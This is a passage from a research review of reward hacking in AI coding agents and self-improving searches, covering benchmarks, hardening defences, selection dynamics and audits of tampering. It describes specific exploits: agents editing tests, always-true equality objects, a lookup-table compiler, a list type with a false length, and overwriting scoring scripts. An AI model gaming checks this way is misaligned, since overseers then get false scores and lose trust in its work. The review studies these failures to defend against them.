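Recent models take shortcuts of this kind, although the evidence comes from experiments that didn't vary access. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven frontier agents gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which left solutions and test files within reach, GPT-5.6 Sol used them in 5.7% to 34.5% of completed runs, depending on the prompt. Both benchmarks included the shortcuts on purpose, so their rates may be much higher than those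 in ordinary work.

Locking the evaluator added about 25–31% to the median runtime of unscripted agents, but only about 2% to that of a control agent that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that an active agent triggers. They didn't report whether the defences changed the quality of the trained models, so the experiment tests whether locks remove exploits but not whether they also prevent improvements.

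### Read-only tests, hidden tests and extra tools

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both effects of restricting access. They altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for instance by requiring a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told agents to follow the instructions, not to edit the tests, and to stop if a test was wrong. An agent can then pass only by cheating, so the pass rate directly measures how often agents cheat. On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other and 76% when a single expected result was wrong.

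Agents could normally read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable versions of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance while still preventing edits. This worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, so read-only tests left more of their exploits available. For example, GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object whose equality check returned true for any text.

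This is some of the best evidence that access can help with both cheating and honest work, since an agent can use a failing test to see what to fix or what to fake. It's much more informative than the Darwin Gödel Machine result, where hiding the checking functions reduced gaming by an unreported amount. Still, the cheating rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often agents cheat when they could do the work.

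Zhong and colleagues also compared agents with simpler and more complex harnesses. On the SWE-bench tasks, the simple harness let the model run shell commands, and the complex one added a text editor, a Python tool and a tool for thinking. Both real performance and cheating rose. But an agent with a shell can already edit any file and run Python, so the added tools made some actions easier without making anything new possible.

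The other set of tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. The simple harness had no tools, so the agent could only submit code. The complex one did widen what the agent could do, by letting it edit files, including the tests. Most models cheated more with the complex harness, sometimes even though they solved fewer of the original puzzles. The main exception was o3. But the complex harness also allowed 25 turns instead of 10. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models cheated more with tools because most of their training had involved tools. If so, the number of possible actions may not explain the increase.

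Zhong and colleagues changed the harness to let agents end a task by flagging it for a person when they thought the tests were wrong. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Agents gained an honest option and kept every exploit they had before, so the result counts against any simple rule that more options mean more gaming.

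### Hardening the environment

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested defences on tasks that agents could solve honestly. Thirteen models worked on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and the reconstruction of damaged datasets. All of them had the same three tools (a shell, a Python interpreter and file access), so the benchmark can't show how exploit rates change when an agent gains or loses a tool. It instead varies the environment those tools can reach.

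In one task, an agent had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method took about eight tool calls. o3 listed the files in its workspace, noticed an index that the evaluator used, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Its output was correct, so Thaman recorded the run as both a success and an exploit. When Thaman removed the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

Thaman compared the standard environment, modelled on common practice in benchmarks, with a hardened one that combined four defences:

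| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes for each task | 5.2% |
| Checks on every intermediate step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Protected evaluator with strict checks on its input | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success was 83.2% in the standard environment and 82.8% in the hardened one, a difference well within chance. The defences removed most exploits without a measurable loss of honest performance. Zhong and colleagues saw a different result with hidden tests, perhaps because most of what Thaman removed, such as a list of answers, was of little use to an honest agent. Removing tests makes it harder for an honest agent to debug.

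Each defence alone removed less than half of the exploits. If each had independently stopped the same share when combined, the four together would have left a rate of about 1.3%. The measured rate was 0.8%, which suggests that they mostly blocked different exploits. The 13 models' rates on standard tasks average 4.6%, not 6.5%, probably because the hardening comparison used a different mix of tasks. Thaman also used fixed rules to detect exploits, so subtler ones might have survived the hardening unnoticed.

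Exploit rates varied greatly between models with the same access. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on standard tasks, while o3 had a rate of 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. R1-Zero's post-training relied on reinforcement learning, but the two models' post-training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. These differences between models are larger than the effect of any single defence on the average model.

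Harder tasks also increased gaming. Thaman made versions with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, which raised the typical number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Thaman argues that models turn to exploits when the honest solution becomes complicated enough compared with the exploit. If that is right, a search might become more likely to game its score as it approaches a plateau, even if nobody widens its space, because further improvements get harder to find while exploits get no harder.

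I'd be cautious about that explanation, however.

Thaman says the exploit surface stayed the same. However, the harder versions also contained more decoys, which the hardened environment removed because agents might exploit them. In contrast to Thaman, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Their explanation is that even cheating takes work in a complicated codebase.

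Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needs the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the evaluator grades on data the agent can't see, so this change may explain the jump more than the length of the chain does.

### Restrictions that nothing enforced

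Designers can also limit how much of a program each edit may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used language models to evolve code for computer systems, reports that gaming was significantly more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made small, targeted edits. This is close to the claim that wider spaces produce more gaming, and it comes from the kind of search this report covers. But it is an observation from practice, and the paper gives no rates to show how large the difference was.

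Limiting a search to small edits does little to prevent gaming if those edits can change any part of the code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. The designers marked the block of code that the search could change, but OpenEvolve, the software that ran the search, didn't enforce those markers for targeted edits, and its default prompt didn't mention them. One exploit changed code that was supposed to be locked. Another kept everything in memory, which was possible because the evaluator never checked whether a rule stayed within its memory budget.

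The same problem can ruin an experiment that varies access. *Kepler* (2026) tested how much the harness of its agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games contributed by running six control agents without the harness's tools. The tools were still on the disk, and all six agents found them. Three copied them, and the other three wrote short programs that called the originals. The developers then withdrew their published claim that the harness gave roughly no net advantage. The control agents' search space was everything they could reach on the disk, which was much wider than the experiment's design assumed.

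### Comparing existing agent searches

No experiment described here widened a self-improving agent's search space step by step and counted its exploits. The closest substitute is a comparison of existing systems from Wang and colleagues' audit of harness tampering, in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, examined the edits in released runs. It flagged at least one problem in 18.3% of iterations for AFlow, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for Hyperagents and 84.6% for Hu and colleagues' method.

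As the trade-off predicts, AFlow, which has a fairly restricted space, has the lowest tampering rate, and Hyperagents, which can edit more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a higher rate than that system. But Hu and colleagues' method has the highest rate, although it writes only one function. The systems also differ in their models, tasks and selection rules, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the space. Wang and colleagues define tampering broadly, including missing records and wrongly attributed results. On edits with known answers, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

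The controlled experiments each test a different part of the claimed trade-off:

| Experiment | What changed | Part of the claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Long and Rinard | The patches a search could produce | Whether a wider space adds both correct and false results, and which the search finds first |
| Pan and colleagues | Action resolution, network size and training | Whether a more capable agent serves a flawed proxy at the expense of the true reward |
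| Atinafu and Cohen | Write access to the evaluator, read access to test data | Whether closing a route stops the exploits that use it |
| Zhong and colleagues | Access to tests, tools and a way to stop | Whether the same access helps both cheating and honest work |
| Thaman | The files and checks around a fixed set of tools | Whether restrictions can remove exploits and leave task success intact |

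Only Long and Rinard widened a search space and counted both the correct and the false results, and their search didn't use a language model. The other experiments tested either trained policies or single attempts by an agent, so they leave out the many rounds of selection that could make a rare exploit matter.

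## What can still be gamed when the evaluator cannot be edited?

SPR and Prophet could not edit their tests, but most of the patches that passed did not fix the bug. The problem grows when a language model writes a whole program, because a few dozen tests then have to represent everything the program should do.

### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, a coding agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests it can run while working. Each visible test checks a single feature, and the held-out tests check combinations of those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the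 groups, while a held-out test can combine all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, and each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

One database program passed every visible test but 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 percentage points. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a program works, since one that fails every test has a gap of zero.

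Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode), each in a search that repeatedly proposed new versions of the program. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out tests, especially on big tasks. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

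The agents could write any program they liked for both small and large tasks, so this trend doesn't show that a wider search space leads to more gaming. However, the larger tasks had fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or one test per 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines have an average of 54 for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. Bigger programs are also harder to write, which may explain some of the trend.

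### A compiler that memorised its tests

The most blatant exploit came from Codex, on a task to write a C compiler. The agent took the programs in the visible tests, ran them through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a fingerprint of each program it received, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

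Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE, the search method in this run, expands the highest-scoring program, so it expanded the table instead. In the invented sorting example, stored answers displaced radix sort in the same way.

Hiding the expected outputs would not have prevented this exploit, because the agent didn't need to read them. It could read the test programs and run GCC. Removing GCC from the machine would have blocked that route without taking away anything the task required.

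Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. Much more often, agents wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. In the database program with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows couldn't find a column from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't think the agents did this on purpose. An agent that fixes failing tests one at a time tends to produce a program like that.

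### Gaming or lack of skill?

Weaker models passed about as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this larger gap that less capable models tend to game the tests more, but the gap could also simply reflect weaker programming. Getting a single feature to work is easier than designing a database in which all the features work together, so a weak programmer who is trying honestly will also pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones.

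In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If the agents had the skill and lacked only the feedback, the gap between visible and held-out scores should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others, which suggests that the combinations were hard to get right even with feedback. The database result is also weak evidence, because that task has only 11 held-out tests and the 26-point drop amounts to about three of them.

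So part of the gap probably reflects a lack of skill, though nobody has measured how much. This may also explain why the result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found more gaming with larger networks. Their agents found better ways to satisfy a bad proxy, such as parking a car on the ramp, while most failures in SpecBench are unfinished work that the visible tests didn't detect. A better model should finish more of that work, but it won't necessarily avoid lookup tables. The agent that built one was running GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not a weak model at the time of the experiment.

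A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows that serious work can have gaps too. Its developers tested it on more than 900 C programs that compiler writers use to find bugs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The developers' test programs were all valid, so they didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

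Its gap of 14.5 points is larger than the 10-point gap of Codex's genuine compiler, which failed more than half of the held-out tests. The 14.5-point figure also understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection the developers had used. If the first compiler passed all 150, its gap on the other 149 was about 31 points.

### What longer searches did

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after each step and found that the typical gap stayed above zero throughout, although a longer search might in principle turn a collection of separate features into a working program. The 90th-percentile gap often grew. No search method was reliably better than the others. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE, which explores several branches, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three methods.

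The gap between the visible and held-out scores can widen while both are rising, as long as the visible score rises faster, so a growing gap doesn't mean that the programs got worse. The gap has to be small at the start of a run because it can't exceed the visible score, and the program passes few tests of any kind at that stage.

An earlier study by the same team, which they include as an appendix, has a measure that is easier to interpret. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up 43 graphics-processor kernels. The search used only each kernel's speed when run by itself. The held-out test put the kernel into a full model and measured how fast that model trained. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks had a faster kernel but no faster training. After 100 steps, the figure was 57.8%. In some of these cases, the search had found a trick, such as a kernel that works only for certain input sizes. Others may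 have been real improvements to a kernel that takes up too little of the training time to matter. The figure would also rise even if the share of tricks stayed constant, because a task can be counted only after the search has found some speedup.

The team asked the agent to review its own search for signs of gaming whenever the score reached a new high. This reduced the gaming rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems. The self-review adds no tests and doesn't change the score, so the search still rewards exploits as much as before.

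### A perfect security score for insecure code

SpecBench's agents wrote ordinary programs, but *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a search that could rewrite nearly all of an agent's harness. The agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Ordinary tests checked that the code worked, and an attack based on a known vulnerability checked that it was secure. The combined score counted only tasks on which the code passed both. On the 30 tasks used in the search, the starting harness scored 66.7% for function, 56.7% for security and 46.7% combined.

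In one version of the experiment, the search found a harness that scored 100% on all three. Yu and colleagues read through its runs and found that the code it wrote was insecure. The harness had not tampered with anything. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container with no network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. Yu and colleagues don't explain how the insecure code got past the attacks.

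This version differed from a more successful one in two ways. It accepted any new harness whose functional score did not fall, regardless of security, and it let the model that proposed edits read the evaluator's raw error messages. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule because it used scores from the same tasks on which the search was trying to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, since their successful method also chose harnesses by their scores on those 30 tasks. The error messages probably mattered too. The acceptance rule gave security no weight, yet the security score reached 100%, perhaps because the messages showed the model what each attack checked for. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

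Separate runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same benchmark show more clearly what a harness can do without touching the evaluator. One of the resulting harnesses treated every vulnerability as an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory, in the code for decoding UTF-8 text. Another worked through a list of repairs that made sense only for out-of-bounds writes. A third relied on the programmer having allocated slightly too little memory for one kind of text. These assumptions held often enough on the search tasks for the harnesses to survive, but the security gain disappeared on held-out tasks.

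An assumption like this can fit in a few lines of a prompt and might look like useful expert advice. A reviewer would recognise it as an exploit only if they knew that other tasks involve different vulnerabilities.

Yu and colleagues also ran the search without the container and the file protection. The agent went straight to the scoring script, and the search reported 100% on everything. This perfect score was worthless, as was the one they got with the evaluator locked.

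### A list with a false length

Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, give it a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function. The system can't modify the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, and reward gaming was still a frequent problem. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

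The study doesn't include the code, but such a trick could work as follows. Suppose the goal is to find as many points as possible that are all at least one unit apart. The evaluator loops over a list of points to check the distance between every pair, then uses the length of the list as the score. In Python, a program can define its own type of list and choose what number it returns as its length. A list of five well-spaced points could therefore pass every distance check and return a length of one million, with no change to the evaluator. A search that could adjust only the coordinates of the points could never find this exploit, because it couldn't define a new type.

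To catch problems like this early, the designers added a critique agent, a language model that reads an experiment's setup before it runs and looks for known kinds of exploit. It was good at finding the common ones, but others still emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many exploits the critique agent caught or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for tools like this is limited. Its instructions list exploits that people have already seen, so a new one has a good chance of getting through. The mathematicians mostly relied on trial and error. They ran a short experiment, looked at the results, repaired the evaluation function and started again.

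That work can take a long time even when the search space is fairly narrow. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), one of the papers that came out of the study, AlphaEvolve wrote a single function. It took a fixed list of numbers describing a singularity, a point where a geometric shape isn't smooth, and returned a rank. The most time-consuming part was revising the design of the experiment until it matched the mathematical goal.

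Some exploits don't need any clever programming. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an earlier account of work with AlphaEvolve, describes evaluators that were supposed to check that a function is positive everywhere but checked only a limited set of points. Suppose an evaluator tests a function at $x = 0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on up to 1, and a candidate is

$$f(x) = 0.1 - \sin^2(10\pi x)$$

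At each of those points, the sine is zero and the function equals 0.1, so it passes. Halfway between them, it equals −0.9. A search that could change only the numbers in this formula could find the function as easily as one that could write any program.

Researchers who evolved electronic circuits ran into the same difficulty decades ago, with physical effects in place of code. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. It worked, but it depended on parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the output, and it did about 7% worse on another area of the same chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a clearer exploit. The goal was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, at 25 kHz.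 Transistors rarely oscillate when a search connects them at random, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, since the signals only had to stay stable for the two milliseconds of the measurement. The designers had given the search ten transistors and a board of switches, but the circuits also used the board's metal tracks as an aerial, so the search space in effect included the computers in the room.

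### Writable scoring, readable answers and thin tests

These exploits have three different sources:

| Source | What the search needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writable scoring | Permission to change the evaluator or something it relies on | The agent that edited the scoring script |
| Readable answers | A way to read or compute the answers, and somewhere to store them | The lookup-table compiler |
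| Tests that cover too little | A design that goes wrong only where no test looks | The function that is positive at eleven points |

Real tasks often have more than one of these weaknesses. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, lists both answer files that its designers had left in the environment and programming tools that the agent could overwrite. In an audit, agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks, although none of the exploits earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so a search could try more exploits than honest solutions with the same number of tokens.

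An honest reading of the tests can also be hard to distinguish from overfitting to them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists test tampering and overfitting to visible tests as separate behaviours, and gives an example of the second from Carbon, a library for handling dates. The agent noticed that the visible tests used the default conversion factors and expected calendar arithmetic, so it wrote code that behaved differently depending on whether the factors were the default ones. The visible tests pass whether this is a sensible reading of what the developers wanted or a shortcut that fails as soon as someone uses other settings.

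The three sources also depend on the search space in different ways. Tampering depends mostly on permissions, while memorising answers requires room to store them. Thin tests can mislead even a search over a handful of numbers, as the positive function shows, but free code can do many more things that the tests might fail to check. For example, the designer of the point-counting evaluator would have had to think of checking that a list was really a list.

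## Does selection remove exploits or pass them on?

When a search picks parents by score, cheating on a task also helps an agent produce descendants, and each descendant starts as a copy of its code. Suppose one version of the sorting program returns stored answers for the 50 test lists. A later edit might make it sort other lists faster, but the stored answers stay, because deleting them would lower the score.

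An exploit keeps working for every descendant that keeps the code. A mediocre agent that does well on ten tasks by luck may also become a parent, but its children tend to fall back to their true level when tested.

### How a high score turns into descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. Zhang and colleagues give agent $i$, with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, the weight

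$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. The first factor is an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around a score of 0.5. The second is a bonus for agents that the search has hardly explored.

An exploit that raises a score from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the first factor by about 21. The advantage is much smaller for an agent that was already good:

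| Honest score | First factor | Gain if an exploit raises the score to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 21 times |
| 0.4 | 0.269 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.0 times |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 1.1 times |

Exploits are therefore most dangerous early in a search under this rule. The SWE-bench search started at a score of 0.2 and ended at 0.5. If ten agents would each score 0.2 honestly and one of them uses an exploit, that agent has a 70% chance of being the next parent, ignoring children. If the other nine score 0.5, its chance is 18%.

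Whether the exploit spreads also depends on how reliably children inherit it. Let $q$ be the share of agents in the archive that carry it, $r$ their advantage in weight, and $t$ the chance that a child keeps it. The share of new children with the exploit is then

$$\frac{t\,r\,q}{rq+1-q}$$

While the exploit is rare, its share of the archive grows if $tr$ is greater than 1. With an advantage of 21, it spreads even if only one child in twenty keeps it, but with an advantage of 2, more than half of the children must keep it. Since a child starts with all of its parent's code and loses the exploit only if an edit removes it, most children will probably keep it.

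The bonus for having few children slows this down less than it might seem to. After 20 children, an agent with a score of 0.9 has slightly less weight than a childless agent with a score of 0.2. But each child that inherits the exploit starts with the full bonus. If every child inherits it, a family of $m$ agents has $m-1$ parent-child links, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{1+n_i}\ \ge\ \frac{m^2}{2m-1}\ >\ \frac{m}{2}$$

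The family keeps more than half the weight it would have had without the bonus, no matter how its tree branches. The rule spreads selection within the family but doesn't stop the family from growing.

One exception is that the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't let an agent with a perfect score become a parent, presumably because its score can't improve any further. An agent that uses an exploit to score exactly 100% therefore has no descendants, but one that scores 99% can have many. The rule offers little protection, because the search can still return the perfect scorer as its best result.

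### A midpoint that moves with the best scores

Hyperagents uses nearly the same formula with two changes. Zhang and colleagues made every agent eligible, including perfect scorers, and replaced the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three highest scores in the archive. The moving midpoint helps selection keep distinguishing stronger agents from weaker ones as scores rise, but exploits that inflate the top scores also raise the midpoint.

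Suppose every honest agent scores 0.2 and one exploit scores 0.9. The midpoint is 0.43, and the exploit has about 11 times the weight of an honest agent, less than under the older rule. Once two children have inherited the exploit and its score, the midpoint rises to 0.9. Before the bonus for few children, each of the three then has about 550 times the weight of an honest agent, compared with 21 times under the older rule. With 50 honest agents in the archive, the family of three would supply about 96% of the next parents under the moving midpoint and 49% under the fixed one. (This gives the honest agents their full bonus, so both figures are a little low.)

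The selection rule is meant to treat a real breakthrough the same way. It uses only scores and numbers of children, so it can't favour high-scoring breakthroughs over high-scoring exploits.

### What an archive preserves

An archive helps a search cross a plateau by keeping agents that score below their parents. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always built on the current best agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on the Polyglot tasks used in the search, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the usual version. Three runs of the usual version on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot gap is probably more than noise.

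The same archive preserves flawed ancestors. It excludes agents that don't compile or can no longer edit code (about half of those generated on SWE-bench), but this test doesn't measure honesty. If a later edit removes an exploit from one agent, the exploit remains in that agent's parent and siblings, which the search can still select.

Although keeping low scorers in an archive does little to eliminate exploits, it also preserves honest agents, which helps the search avoid depending on exploits. A greedy search that finds an exploit worth 0.9 will build everything on it until something scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine would also continue to develop its honest agents, so a person who later discovered the exploit could go back to them.

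Judging agents by their descendants doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring an agent's whole clade (the agent and all its descendants). This should expose an agent that scored well only by luck, since its descendants will score lower. But an inherited exploit would raise the whole clade's score.

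### Scores above ten billion

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can take over parent selection and make the rest of a search meaningless. Their experiments partly test this. Coding agents wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a unit square, scored by the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634. In runs with GPT-5.2-codex and no screening for exploits, the highest recorded scores exceeded ten billion.

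The selection rule gave such programs a large advantage. The search kept five separate populations of up to five programs each, and 70% of the time it chose a parent from the top fifth of a population, which is one program if the population is full. After every 50 programs, it also copied the top scorers into neighbouring populations. A top-scoring exploit would therefore be chosen as the parent about 70% of the time in its own population and would soon spread to others.

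Even so, the best valid packing from these runs scored 2.63599, as high as the best from runs in which a second agent kept detected exploits from becoming parents. The other 30% of selections may have kept valid lineages going, or the good packings may have come before the exploits. GPT-5.2-codex matched the best human result after about a tenth of its token budget, so exploits that took over later might not have lowered the best valid score. Ishibashi and colleagues screened out invalid results from the unscreened runs by discarding scores above 3, which wouldn't remove an exploit with a more believable score. With only two runs per condition, their warning remains plausible but unproven.

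The size of a false score matters more under some selection rules than others. In this search, a false score of ten billion counts only as first place, and the curve in the Darwin Gödel Machine would cap its weight at 1. AFlow's formula depends on how far each design trails the leader, so a design with that score would be selected at least 80% of the time.

Agents might also pick up ideas for exploits from shared records. Some of the screened runs gave agents a database of earlier attempts. The screening agent flagged 16.6% of the programs in those runs and 7.8% in runs without the database. However, the database was supposed to contain only programs that had passed the screening, and a difference between pairs of runs could easily be chance.

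### Planting tampering to test the auditors

To find out what real searches pass on, Wang and colleagues audited the released code changes of several systems. They label each case of tampering in two ways. The first label is the part of the process that the edit affects: execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later rounds. The second is the obligation that the edit breaks, and there are seven of these:

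- A measurement should support the conclusion drawn from it.
- A record should match what happened.
- An edit should follow the required procedure.
- An action should stay within its permissions.
- A protected file should stay intact.
- A result should be credited to the right source.
- A required set, such as a list of tests, should be complete.

The two-line edit that overwrites an agent's accuracy with 1.0 is a recording failure in which the record doesn't match what happened.

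Nobody knew which real edits were tampering, so the team planted known examples. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each recorded change from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow. The two edits in a pair have the same location and apparent purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For instance, both might save a summary of test results, but one leaves out the failures. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor can't identify the tampering just by recognising the model's style.

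The auditors got the whole change and the original files. In one test, with 1,765 samples, they judged particular lines. In a harder one, with 1,801, they had to find the tampering themselves:

| Auditor | Correct about marked lines | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
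| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Training made the small Qwen model flag almost everything. A simple classifier based on the words in an edit got only 56.2% right in the first test, so no obvious set of words marks an edit as tampering. The team chose Luna for the real audit because it was nearly as good as the best models and far cheaper.

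### What the audit found

Luna examined one iteration at a time. The audit covered four self-improving systems, including Hu and colleagues' method under its short name, ADAS. It also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their workspaces but don't evolve their own harness. A "finding" is an edit that Luna judged to be tampering:

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
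|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, the team traced each best agent's ancestry back to the start, counted the findings that were still active, and averaged the counts over runs. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Some of AFlow's final agents had none, but its runs lasted at most 20 iterations, which left less time for problems to accumulate. ADAS's released files don't record which agents descended from which.

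These are the most direct data on inheritance in agent searches. Selection clearly failed to remove many of the flagged edits, but that doesn't mean it favoured them.

### Inherited flaws are not always exploits

Wang and colleagues defined their labels without regard to intent or to whether the edit benefited the agent, so an edit that credits a result to the wrong version or skips a required step counts as a finding even if it doesn't raise the score. Half of the findings in Hyperagents were procedural failures, and 48% of AFlow's concerned the source of a result. Some of these may have inflated scores, but Wang's team didn't rerun the agents without the flagged edits, so the audit doesn't show how many.

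A flaw with no benefit of its own can survive because it arrived with something useful. If one change adds both a better editing tool and a faulty log, selection for the tool also preserves the log. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a neutral mutation spreads alongside a beneficial one. An early edit also has more time to be passed on than a late one, whether or not it involves tampering. To show that selection favours tampering, the audit would have to compare the survival of flagged edits with that of ordinary edits from the same iterations.

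The published averages allow a rough version of that comparison. The final Darwin Gödel Machine agents carried an average of 3.5 findings, about as many as three average iterations produced. For Hyperagents, the equivalent was between five and six iterations. If the winning lineages contained more edits than that, they accumulated findings more slowly than the archive as a whole or lost some along the way. In that case, selection might have worked weakly against tampering. However, the sample is small, since the totals imply about 140 audited iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, less than two full runs.

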